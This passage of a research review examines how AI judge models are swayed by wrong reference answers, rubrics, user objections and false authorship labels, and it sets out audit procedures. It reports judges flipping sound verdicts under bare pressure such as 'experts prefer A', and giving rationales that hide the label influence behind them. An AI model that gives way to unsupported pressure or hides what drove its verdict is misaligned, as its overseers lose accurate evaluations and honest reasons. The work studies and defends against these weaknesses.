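The right choice in a safety pair often depends on whether a model should refuse the request. A judge can't work that out by thinking harder because it is a matter of policy. The rubrics stated the policy, including when a refusal is excessive. On reasoning tasks, a rubric did little and a reference answer helped, but long reasoning worked better than either. The study didn't combine long reasoning with a rubric or a reference, so it doesn't show how much a reference adds for a judge that already reasons well.

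Kumar and colleagues similarly found that the source text accounted for the gain in finding errors, while stating the requirements produced the largest drop in false complaints. A rubric seems to work partly by stopping the judge from applying its own standards, though a judge can still add requirements that aren't in the rubric. Very small judges may not be able to use a rubric at all. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge fell from 47.8% to 44.0% on safety when it had the rubric.

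### Swapping the reference for a wrong one

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones to test whether judges would still grade answers against them. They took questions from four public datasets and made two main kinds of swap. For example, where the reference was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, a random swap used a name from another question, Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and a plausible swap used another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, suggested by GPT-5. They kept only swaps that contradicted what the judges believed.

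For each question, the researchers wrote one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference. Each judge marked both answers against both references, giving four verdicts per question. The right verdict was "correct" whenever the answer matched the reference in the prompt, so a judge could have scored 100% by comparing names and ignoring the facts.

They tested 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows how the accuracy, in percent, of five of them changed on SciQ (science questions) and FreshQA (which includes questions about changing facts).

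| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 96.5 → 70.3 | 98.8 → 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 97.1 → 64.3 | 98.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 98.1 → 69.7 | 98.9 → 97.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 93.9 | 98.8 → 98.9 |
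| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 97.6 → 95.1 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges rely too much on their own knowledge. The best evidence is that the accuracy gap almost disappeared in a third kind of swap, where the wrong reference was the judge's own answer to the question. The gap was also larger when the swapped name was a famous person's, and smaller for facts that change quickly, where a model's own knowledge is probably less firm.

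"Relying on its own knowledge" describes some judges better than others, though. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the reference and 14.5% of the answers that were true. It mostly rejected both, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 30.3% of the matching answers and 57.9% of the true ones, which is closer to ignoring the reference. If each judge had to choose between the two answers, the same forecast as before suggests that GPT-4o would pick the true answer about half the time and Llama about 64% of the time.

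Models trained in reasoning were reliably better at following the reference, but larger models were not. Prompting for reasoning had mixed effects. For GPT-4o on SciQ, it widened the accuracy gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points on random swaps and narrowed it from 22.0 to 17.8 on plausible ones. Telling GPT-4o to use only the reference cut the gap on random swaps to 34.1 points, which is still large.

### Whether a judge should follow a wrong reference

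Lee and colleagues count it as an error when a judge overrides the reference, because the task was to mark against it. That makes sense when the reference defines what is right. For example, if a shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14 yesterday, a judge relying on the old policy would pick the outdated response, which the reference is meant to prevent.

In other systems the reference is only someone's attempt at the correct answer. If an answer key says that Mercury has the shortest day, a judge that overrides it and picks Jupiter has done what the designer wanted. This is the same behaviour as in the shop example, but here following the reference would be wrongful trust. The designer therefore has to decide which kind of reference the system uses and tell the judge. It is probably also worth having the judge report separately when it thinks the reference is wrong, so that a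 person can correct the key.

Krumdick and colleagues tested this second situation. They edited correct references to contain an error that changed the final answer, but scored the judges on whether the responses were really correct. These are the average kappas for five judges, on questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Could the judge answer the question? | No reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
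|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| No | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

When the reference was wrong, judges that could answer the question themselves did no better than judges that couldn't. A few times a judge identified the error and overruled the reference, but most of the correct responses that passed did so by accident, for example because the judge wrongly stated that the response matched the reference.

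This looks like the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found, but the two studies used different kinds of wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues used full worked solutions with one mistake in them, while the largest drops in the swapping study came from absurd names. Most judges followed the reference much more often when the swap was plausible. So judges seem to follow a wrong reference unless it is obviously wrong. That is a problem because the mistakes in real answer keys are mostly subtle.

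### Challenging a verdict

A judge can also receive guidance after its verdict, when a user or another model disputes it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 pairs. After each verdict, they repeated the question, neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, or argued for the response it had rejected. They argued by expressing doubt, saying that experts disagreed, or giving reasons.

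Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and the neutral request changed none. The arguments changed 49% of verdicts overall, and the claim about experts changed 74%. A judge can therefore be almost perfectly consistent when the question is repeated and still change its verdict when someone objects.

Where human preferences were available, 64% of these changes were for the worse. The judges changed 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with people and only 45% of those that agreed, but 68% of the verdicts had agreed to begin with, so the judges changed more good verdicts than bad ones. These rates imply that agreement fell from 68% to about 55%.

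If a judge starts with accuracy *p*, challenges help only when

rate of changing wrong verdicts / rate of changing right verdicts > *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.68, the judge has to change wrong verdicts at more than 2.1 times the rate of right ones to become more accurate. These judges changed them at only 1.2 times the rate. A judge that is right 90% of the time would need a ratio above 9, so it is a bad idea to challenge a good judge routinely unless the challenges are well informed.

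In that experiment the objection always opposed the judge's verdict. Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the favoured response didn't depend on the verdict, so about half the messages agreed with the judge. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they ended up with the favoured response no more often than after a neutral request. If the neutral request again changed no verdicts, the judges must have abandoned a verdict about as often when the message supported it as when it opposed it. They may therefore have been reacting more to being challenged than to the content of the challenge. The sample is small and both judges are old models, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

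A justified correction needs a reason about the responses that the judge can check, such as "Response B counts the integers from −14 to 4 as 20". The most effective challenge, "Experts prefer response A", gave no such reason. Dutta and Moharir also found that the judges' new explanations had little in common with their old ones, which they take as a sign of rationalisation. This is weak evidence, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also need a new explanation. The judges' confidence ratings didn't help either, since they were between 70 and 100 for every verdict.

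A designer can use labelled pairs to tell whether a judge is correcting itself or just giving way to objections. For each pair, the designer makes the same kind of objection in two separate conversations, once in favour of each response. A judge that gives way will change its verdict in both cases, instead of only when the objection is right. Dutta and Moharir suggest making the judge name a specific error before it can change its verdict, but they haven't tested this. A system that doesn't need objections can end the conversation after the verdict.

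### A four-cell test for any guidance

The same test works for references, rubrics and objections. It sorts decisive pairs by whether the judge was right without the guidance and whether the guidance supports the right response. The invented counts below are for 400 pairs and two judges that are equally accurate without guidance. When given guidance, one judge picks whichever response the guidance supports, and the other weighs the guidance before choosing.

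| Judge alone | Guidance | Pairs | Copying judge right | Weighing judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 240 | 240 | 232 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 80 | 52 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| All pairs | | 400 | 320 | 320 |

Both judges improve from 280 right verdicts to 320 (70% to 80%), so their overall accuracy is the same. The middle rows show how they differ. The weighing judge makes 28 wrongful dismissals (80 − 52) and 12 wrongful trusts (40 − 28), while the copying judge makes no wrongful dismissals and 40 wrongful trusts.

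The difference matters once the quality of the guidance changes. The next table holds each judge's success rate in each cell fixed and varies how often the guidance is right. In the first row, the guidance is right half the time, whether or not the judge was right without it.

| Guidance is right on | Copying judge | Weighing judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 50% | 71% |
| 80% of pairs (as above) | 80% | 80% |
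| 100% of pairs | 100% | 87% |

The copying judge would get a perfect score on a test that uses only correct references. Such a test is easy to run by accident, because benchmark designers try to make every reference correct.

A simpler measure is how often the judge repeats wrong guidance. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) calls this the reference-follow rate and corrects it for chance, which is 1/(*K* − 1) for *K* possible labels. With only two possible verdicts, every wrong verdict matches the wrong guidance, so chance is 1 and the correction divides by zero. In the invented counts, the weighing judge gives a wrong verdict on 44 of the 80 pairs with wrong guidance, a follow rate of 55%. But it was also wrong on 32 of those 44 without guidance. Among the pairs it got right alone, it followed wrong guidance only 30% of the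 time.

To run the test on a real judge, a designer can:

1. Record the judge's verdict on each pair without guidance, in both orders, and repeat some of the runs to see how often it changes by itself.
2. Show every pair again in fresh conversations, once with right guidance and once with wrong guidance, keeping the order of the responses the same.
3. Count the right verdicts in each cell.
4. Weight the cells by how often they occur in the real system.

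Testing every pair with both kinds of guidance avoids cells with very few pairs. The 40 pairs in the second row of the invented table would give a margin of error of about 14 points, but testing 400 pairs both ways would put 280 in that cell.

The wrong guidance should be plausible and ideally come from mistakes the real source has made. Absurd references would make a judge look much better at resisting errors than it is. When the judge is comparing two responses, the wrong reference should also match the wrong response. If it matches neither, both look wrong and the judge may declare a tie.

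An unrelated reference is a useful control because it shows whether the extra text alone changes verdicts. In the tests by Krumdick and colleagues, overall agreement was about the same with references from other questions (0.50) as with no reference (0.46), so the harm from wrong references came from their content. The audit of speech judges also tests placement by putting the same wrong label before the question, after it, in the system instruction or in the rubric as a hint. If the results depend on placement, the four counts are valid only for the prompt layout that produced them.

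## What false authorship labels do to a verdict

An authorship label names a writer or a type of writer but, unlike a reference answer or a rubric, contains nothing about the question. Researchers can measure its influence fairly easily by keeping both responses the same, changing the stated author, and counting how many verdicts change.

### Changing only the label

In the Jupiter pair, a small model wrote the correct response and a larger model wrote the wrong one. The illustrative table below shows four versions of the prompt that differ only in their labels.

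| Condition | Label on the Jupiter response | Label on the Mercury response |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | None |
| True | Small model | Large model |
| Swapped | Large model | Small model |
| Placebo | Batch K | Batch R |

Suppose the judge picks Jupiter when blind and Mercury when it sees the true labels. It may trust large models, it may react to the presence of any label, or its verdict may vary between runs. Comparing the true and swapped conditions rules out a reaction to the mere presence of labels, because both prompts contain the same words. Position bias also cancels out, because the responses stay in the same order. The placebo condition measures the reaction to labels in general, and repeating the blind prompt measures random variation. Comparing the blind and true conditions is more practical, because it shows what would happen if a designer removed the labels from a working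 system.

Studies usually report the net change in verdicts, which can be smaller than the number of verdicts that changed. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the judge picks the first response 60 times when that response has the favoured label, and 46 times when the second response has it. The net change is 14 verdicts, but if 22 moved towards the label and 8 moved away from it, 30 changed in total.

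A false label doesn't depend on which response is right, so it tends to move *aₕ* and *aₘ* in the same direction. On the earlier invented set, with 150 corrections and 50 spoiled answers, the verifier with 70% accuracy got 640 questions right. If a label made the verifier 10 percentage points less likely to accept any guidance, the total would fall to 630. A label that made it 10 points more likely to accept would raise the total to 650, but only because this guidance corrects more answers than it spoils.

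### Two summaries by the same model

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one language model write two summaries of the same document. They told the judges that one summary came from a language model and the other from "TradML", an older kind of machine-learning program that builds summaries from sentences copied from the document. The judges were five small open models, and each gave 1,000 verdicts per condition. Two people who checked 100 pairs saw no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them respectively, so the right verdict was usually a tie.

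The main measure is the label-directed shift:

shift = max(0, share choosing the favoured summary with labels − share choosing it blind)

Llama-3.1-8B favoured the summary labelled as a language model's, choosing it in 86% of comparisons with labels and 47% without labels, a shift of 0.39. The table gives this shift for three kinds of prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
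|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.509 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.390 | 0.550 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.450 | 0.714 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.290 | 0.699 | 0.010 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.490 | 0.583 | 0.001 |

Two of these entries don't match the paper's own counts, which give 0.46 for Gemma with the plain prompt and 0.66 for Zephyr with structured reasoning.

The structured prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. Tapwal and colleagues think this increased the shift because nothing fixed the evidence in advance, so the judge could use each criterion to argue for the favoured summary. A simpler reason may also be that the judges declared more ties when blind. With the plain prompt, they never declared a tie and chose the favoured summary about half the time when blind, so the shift could not go much above 0.5. Three of the five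 judges reached that maximum by choosing the favoured summary every time they saw the labels. With structured reasoning, the judges declared ties in 71% to 84% of blind comparisons, which left far more room for a shift.

When the summaries were labelled, four of the five judges chose the favoured one less often with structured reasoning than with the plain prompt. Gemma chose it 68% of the time instead of 100%. Structured reasoning helped the judges identify the summaries as about equal, but the labels undid most of that benefit.

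*Proof-Before-Preference* has the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before giving a verdict. The judge then scores both summaries using only those notes, and the scores determine the winner. With this prompt, judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, with or without labels, and their other choices split almost evenly. Ties are the right result for equal summaries, but a verifier also has to pick the better response when there is one, and the tests of this prompt mostly used equal pairs.

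The result with swapped labels is hard to interpret. If the judges were following the labels, their preference should have moved to the other summary. In the paper's counts, judges given the plain prompt still chose "summary 1" in 75% to 100% of cases. If "summary 1" means the same text as before, as the description suggests, the judges preferred that text regardless of its label. If it means whichever text had the language-model label, they followed the label both times. Tapwal and colleagues describe the result once as following the misleading label and once as moving away from it.

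Another of their tests fits the second reading. Judges first received swapped labels and then the true ones, and with the plain prompt they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. But a judge may also change its verdict just because someone questions it, so this result doesn't confirm that reading.

Part of the shift probably came from the judges reacting to any label at all. With placebo labels and the plain prompt, Mistral chose the same side in all 1,000 comparisons, while Qwen moved towards the other side. The figures of 0.29 to 0.51 are therefore good evidence that labels can decide a close comparison, but weaker evidence that these judges prefer work by language models. The study gives no confidence intervals, and the models it used as judges are small and fairly old.

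Labels also had almost no effect when the two texts were identical. The judges declared a tie about 98% of the time. This test may have used a different prompt, since the plain prompt produced no ties in the main tests.

### Calling a response the judge's own

A judge may recognise its own writing style, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having the judges assess choices instead of prose. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made each one.

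For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own selections with one by another model. They allowed a pair only if the judge's blind scores differed by at most 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each criterion. This produced 40 pairs per judge. The judge then scored every selection under two labels, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". These are the average scores:

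| Real author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average by about 0.4 points, whoever the real author was. Each selection received both labels, so differences in quality can't explain the gap between the columns. The researchers matched the two groups in the rows to start with nearly equal scores, so they could also check whether the label affected a judge's own selections differently, and it didn't.

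But the matching relied on the judge's own blind scores, so it would have hidden any self-preference if the judge had already overrated its own selections when blind. The tiny difference between the rows is therefore poor evidence against self-preference.

The blind scores are better evidence. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores, but some models' selections were probably better, since most judges scored them highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The judges' remaining preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed the preference to vary between judges.

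The label worked in different ways on different judges. This table gives the change from the blind score for five of them.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |

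Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of work labeled as someone else's. If either model compared two responses with opposite labels, the gap the labels create between the scores would matter, and that gap is about the same for both models. But Chae and colleagues had judges score one selection at a time, so the effect on direct comparisons is unknown.

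They repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a smaller effect than in the first experiment. It made proposals seem more novel and exciting but slightly less feasible. Neither experiment used questions with known answers.

These results are a warning for any system in which a model chooses between its own answer and someone else's. If the prompt labels the answers "your answer" and "another model's suggestion", the verifier will probably commit more wrongful dismissals than if the prompt labels them A and B.

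### Human, expert, model or unknown source

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached labels to 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum (the ELI5 dataset) and 100 pairs of short stories (LitBench), all written by people. The prompt stated, for example, that a human expert in the field had written response 1, or that response 2 came from an unknown source.

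The paper defines its measure, the *verdict shift rate*, as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but calculates it as a net difference. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when that story had the human label and the second had the model label. With the labels swapped, it chose the first story 62% of the time, so the rate is 16 points. This rate compares two opposite labellings, so it is likely to be larger than a shift from a blind baseline, which is what the summary experiment measured. The table gives the shift in percentage points towards the first label named in each column.

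| Judge and texts | Human over unknown | Human over model | Model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 6 | 22 | 5 |

The expert label affected GPT-4o more than the plain human label did, shifting its verdicts on the explanations by 18 points compared with an unknown source. Each point is one pair out of 100, so many of these differences are too small to trust individually. But they are all in the same direction, and the largest are on stories, which have no correct answer to constrain the judge.

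Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. On the explanations, the human label gave four of the judges a shift of 6 or 7 points over the model label. On the stories, the shifts were mostly larger:

| Judge | Human over model, stories | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 points | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 points | 0% |
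| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 points | 0% |

GPT-4o's results on the stories are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the same runs and don't count as a replication.

In *The Silent Judge*, no rationale mentioned the label. The judges explained their choices by the clarity, fluency or completeness of the text. How much this counts against them depends on how far the labels shifted their verdicts. A net shift of 45 points means that the verdict changed on at least 45 of every 100 pairs when only the labels differed. On each of those pairs, the labels must have altered at least one of the two verdicts, so a judge that always disclosed their influence would mention them in at least 22% of its rationales. Gemma mentioned them in 1.5%. For a shift of 6 points, the minimum is only about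 3%, so finding no mentions is much less surprising.

Some judges mentioned other facts about the author. When the labels described authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned this in 76% of its rationales on explanations. On stories, it did so in only 13%, although the label shifted its verdicts by 74 points. When the labels gave the author's race, it mentioned race in 46% of its rationales on explanations, but the net shift was only 3 points. Searching rationales for references to the author is therefore a poor way to find this bias, because a label can affect a verdict without being mentioned, or be mentioned and make little difference. Swapping the labels tests for the bias directly and takes little effort.

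### Labels with real model names

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges on 439 pairs, comparing the effect of well-known model names with that of anonymous aliases. Between 12% and 17% of verdicts changed, but 7% to 14% also changed when the judges saw the same prompt again. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves an effect of at most about 6 percentage points for the names, and none for GPT-4-Turbo.

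*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports a much larger effect. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts written by all three models. Claude's text scored 60% with its true label and 18.48% with the Gemini label. The drop can't be attributed to the name "Gemini" alone, because the other texts' labels also changed, and ChatGPT's text now had Claude's name on it. Real names also mix the effect of a model's reputation with the effect of the judge believing the work is its own, which is why Chae and colleagues left them out.

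*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) examines three newer judges: OpenAI's Sol, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Argon. It divides each judge's label bias into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a part that varies by text. The persistent part made up 57% of the bias for Sol, 62% for Argon and only 19% for Sonnet. These shares are rough because they come from four texts. If they are approximately right, a designer can't fix label bias by subtracting a constant from each model's score. The direction of the bias isn't predictable either, since Sonnet favoured its rivals' labels while Argon penalised them.

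### Removing the author from the prompt

The simplest remedy is to keep the judge from seeing who wrote what:

1. Call the responses A and B, and remove model names, file names, timestamps and any sentence in which a response identifies its author.
2. Show both responses as quoted text in a fresh conversation. If one of them appears as the judge's own earlier message, its place in the conversation works as a label.
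3. Randomise the positions for every pair, so that position can't stand in for the author.
4. Store the record of who wrote which response outside the prompt, and have the program look it up only after the verdict. If the judge can open files or search logs, the record should be out of its reach there too.

Ye and colleagues suggest telling the judge to disregard the author's identity. This may help when some information about the author has to stay, but deleting the label is safer because it doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction. Deletion also takes fewer steps than Proof-Before-Preference.

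Proof-Before-Preference is more useful against cues inside the text, which a program can't simply delete. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant sentences, the verdicts shifted towards it by 0.04 to 0.11 with the plain prompt and by 0.09 to 0.14 with structured reasoning. With Proof-Before-Preference, the shift was at most 0.02.

A response's style may reveal its author even after names are removed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tried to disguise the author by altering the responses. It focused on harmful self-preference, where a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Changing some of the wording reduced this preference, but it came back when the researchers went further and neutralised the style. Their explanation is that a judge can also recognise its own answer by the opinion it expresses, which is all that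 remains once the style is gone.

Rewriting can't remove that last clue without changing the answer itself, and a verifier has to judge the difference between the two answers. Heavy rewriting could also introduce mistakes into a correct response, so probably only light edits are worth trying.

A recognisable author does not always lead to bias, however. In the story experiment, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection with 50.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, yet the judges showed little self-preference when blind. A designer can run a similar check by having a separate model guess the author of each response. If it does no better than chance, the blinding probably works. If it does well, the designer still has to test, on pairs with known answers, whether the judge favours one source.

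Even in blind judging, a judge may still accept an error because it would make the same one, and it may invent an author when the prompt names none.

### When the author counts as evidence

The experimenters assigned their labels regardless of who wrote the text, so the labels carried no information about quality, but the judges couldn't know that. Someone who can't check a medical answer can reasonably give more weight to one from a doctor. Chu and Huang cite a study in which both human and model judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled human rather than AI. The experiments measure how much a label influences a verdict. Whether that influence does harm depends on how informative the labels are in a particular system.

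For a decisive pair, the calculation is fairly simple if the judge's errors are independent of the source's:

odds that the guided answer is right = odds from the source's record × odds from the judge's reading

In the earlier invented example, the guided answer is right on 150 of 200 decisive pairs, so the odds in its favor are 3 to 1. Suppose a blind judge that is right 70% of the time prefers the unguided answer. This multiplies the odds by 3/7, giving 9/7, a probability of about 56%. The guided answer is still more likely to be right, which is why always accepting guidance beat this judge. If the judge were right 90% of the time, the odds would be 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%, and the system should follow the judge.

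An author's track record matters most when the judge is weak. If the judge can check every step of a solution, knowing who wrote it adds nothing.

Counting the source's record twice can make the system accept an answer it should reject. Suppose the judge's reading of the text favours the unguided answer by 6 to 1, and the source's record favours the guided answer by 3 to 1. Counting the record once gives odds of 2 to 1 against the guided answer, so the system should reject it. If the judge has seen the author's name and already allowed for the record, it reports those 2 to 1 odds itself. If the program then multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 3 to 2 in favour of the guided answer, and the system accepts it.

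Double-counting can also happen inside the judge. A strong model usually writes clearer and more complete answers, and these qualities are already visible in the text. The judge counts the same advantage twice if it raises a response's score for those qualities and then raises it again for the model's name.

Authorship should never affect verdicts used to rank models. Otherwise, a model could keep winning because of the reputation it gained from earlier wins. Authorship also shouldn't affect verdicts used as training data, because a model trained on them would learn any bias towards famous names.

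A run-time verifier, by contrast, only needs to deliver the right answer. Even so, it is better to leave the source's name out of the prompt and have the program apply the source's record once, after a blind verdict. The designer can then measure that record on questions like the ones the system will face. A source that is right on 75% of decisive pairs overall might be right on 90% of those about history and only 50% of those about mathematics, and the judge can't learn either figure from a name in the prompt.

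## Checking what the judge invents in its reasoning

A program can keep every model's name out of the prompt, but the judge may still write one into its reasoning. In an invented example, a user asks how many days there are from 1 March to 1 May. Response A, from a small model, answers 60, "two months of 30 days each". Response B, from a larger model, gives the correct answer of 61, with 31 days in March and 30 in April. The judge isn't told which model wrote which response. Before picking A, it writes, "Response A appears to come from the stronger model, so its arithmetic is more reliable. Response B is probably a smaller model's attempt."

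Nothing in the prompt supports the claim about the authors, and the stored record shows that it is false. A person reading the rationale would have trouble noticing the error, because the prompt doesn't contradict the claim and the conclusion follows reasonably from it. To catch the error, someone has to compare the rationale with the record of who wrote what.

### Four errors that end in the same verdict

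The table uses the same pair, and all of its rows are illustrations. In every row, the judge ends with "A".

| Error | What the invented judge does |
|---|---|
| Invented author | It sees no labels, and writes that A comes from the stronger model |
| Reversed authors | It sees correct labels, and writes them down the wrong way round |
| Misassigned content | It praises A for counting 31 days in March, which only B does |
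| Wrong letter | It explains that 61 is right and that B gives this answer, then writes "A" |

Of the four errors, only invented and reversed authors are authorship hallucinations. The four need different repairs. Without labels, the judge can't reverse the authors, but it can still invent one, confuse the two texts or write the wrong letter. If only the letter is wrong, the judge has compared the texts properly, and a better output format may be enough to fix the error.

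A claim about an author can also be true by luck. A blind judge that guesses which of two models wrote a response will be right about half the time, so for every false claim there is probably a true one that was also a guess. An audit should record both, even though only the false ones count as hallucinations. Some claims are better than guesses, since a judge may reasonably infer an author from a response's style. This inference does harm when the judge gives the supposed author more weight than the response's content.

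### Looking for cases that arose unprompted

A limited search found no study or case report of a judge making an authorship error unprompted, so this report has no figure for how often it happens. MentorCollab's verifier repeatedly chooses between two models' unlabeled text, but its output wouldn't show whether it relied on a belief about authorship. The version that Wang and colleagues prompt returns only a letter, and the one they train returns only a number.

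Asking the verifier for a rationale would create something to audit, but it might also change the verdicts. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran twelve judges with and without rationales and compared their verdicts with human labels. They scored agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts. Writing a rationale before each verdict raised the average score by 1.4 points when the judges assessed five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion in a separate call. The rise came mostly from three weak judges, whose output also became easier for the program to read. Six of the other nine scored lower with rationales. A designer who adds rationales for auditing should therefore measure *aₕ* and *aₘ* again.

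The experiments with supplied labels show that a false belief about who wrote a response can change the verdict, but they don't measure how often judges form such beliefs on their own. They also show that a label can shift verdicts without being mentioned in any rationale. Counting the authorship claims in a log therefore probably underestimates how many verdicts depend on a belief about the author.

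There is more evidence of the other two errors, misassigned content and wrong letters. GPT-4 misassigned content when it credited the Mona Lisa to the wrong assistant's list. A wrong letter is a verdict that contradicts the conclusion of the judge's own rationale. In 64 verdicts, Jeong and colleagues' judges described the worse response's weaknesses and chose it anyway. These look like wrong letters, but many of them may not be, because a judge can admit that a response has a weakness and still argue that it is the better one.

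### How to audit authorship claims

A designer who already keeps the record of authors outside the prompt can check for authorship hallucinations in five steps:

1. Save each rationale together with its prompt.
2. Extract every statement about who or what wrote a response. A search for company names and words like "model" or "version" will find most of them. A second language model can look for indirect ones, such as "the more advanced assistant", and a person should check a sample of its results.
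3. Compare each claim with the record, and mark it as true, false or too vague to check.
4. Rerun every verdict that came with a false claim, leaving the claim out.
5. Rerun the same verdicts with the claim still in place, and subtract the changes that occur anyway.

The cleanest way to leave the claim out is to cut the rationale just before it and have the judge continue from there. In the comparison run, the judge continues from just after the claim, so the two runs differ only in that statement. If the provider doesn't let users edit a model's partial output, the alternative is to add an instruction that the authors are unknown, but that also changes the prompt, and a change of wording can alter verdicts by itself.

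As a made-up example, suppose an audit finds 44 false claims, and 15 of the 44 verdicts change when the judge runs again without the claim. If the judge's flip rate is 14%, about 6 of the 44 verdicts would have changed anyway (44 × 0.14), so the claims may account for about 9 of the changes.

The subtraction depends on how the designer measured the 14%. Here, it is how often a second run disagrees with the first. Yagubyan's average of 13.6% looks similar but corresponds to about 24% disagreement between two single runs. At 24%, the designer should expect about 11 changes even if the claims had no effect, leaving only 4 to attribute to them. Fifteen or more changes would then occur by chance in about 9% of audits, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at 14%.

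An average flip rate is a poor baseline here. A judge probably speculates about authors most when the responses are hard to tell apart, and its verdicts on such pairs are also the least stable. The last step therefore reruns the same 44 verdicts instead of using a rate measured on other pairs.

### Why only some changes are repairs

In the same example, suppose all 44 pairs were decisive, the judge always named a winner, and it was initially wrong on 24 pairs.

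| First verdict | Pairs | Changed without the claim | Expected to change anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Right | 20 | 4 | 2.8 |
| All | 44 | 15 | 6.2 |

Of the 15 changed verdicts, 11 went from wrong to right and 4 went from right to wrong. The second kind of change can happen when a false claim had helped by accident, for example when the judge credited the stronger model with a correct response that the weaker model wrote. All 15 changes are relevant to whether the claims influence verdicts, but reporting all 15 as repairs would count 4 new mistakes as successes.

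Ordinary instability also turns some wrong verdicts right, and subtracting those leaves about 8 of the 11 repairs. Replacing all 44 verdicts with their reruns would give 7 more right answers, since 11 wrong verdicts became right and 4 right ones became wrong.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 44 claims. The 15 changes are 34% of the verdicts, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 49%. Even if repairs and new mistakes were equally likely, 11 or more of the 15 changes would be repairs about 6% of the time. Getting a bigger sample takes a lot of judging because a designer can't decide how many false claims the judge will make. If 2% of rationales contained one, finding 44 would take about 2,200 rationales. Running each of the 44 verdicts several times gives a better estimate for those verdicts but adds no new claims.

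Zhou and colleagues measure a bias by adding an irrelevant feature and looking only at verdicts that were right beforehand, which separates bias from judgment error. They argue that an earlier benchmark could not separate the two because it measured only whether verdicts stay the same. An authorship audit applies similar logic in reverse, looking for wrong verdicts that become right, because it starts after the judge has made its claim. A designer can also run Zhou and colleagues' version by inserting the false claim into rationales that led to right verdicts and counting how many verdicts turn wrong.

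### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

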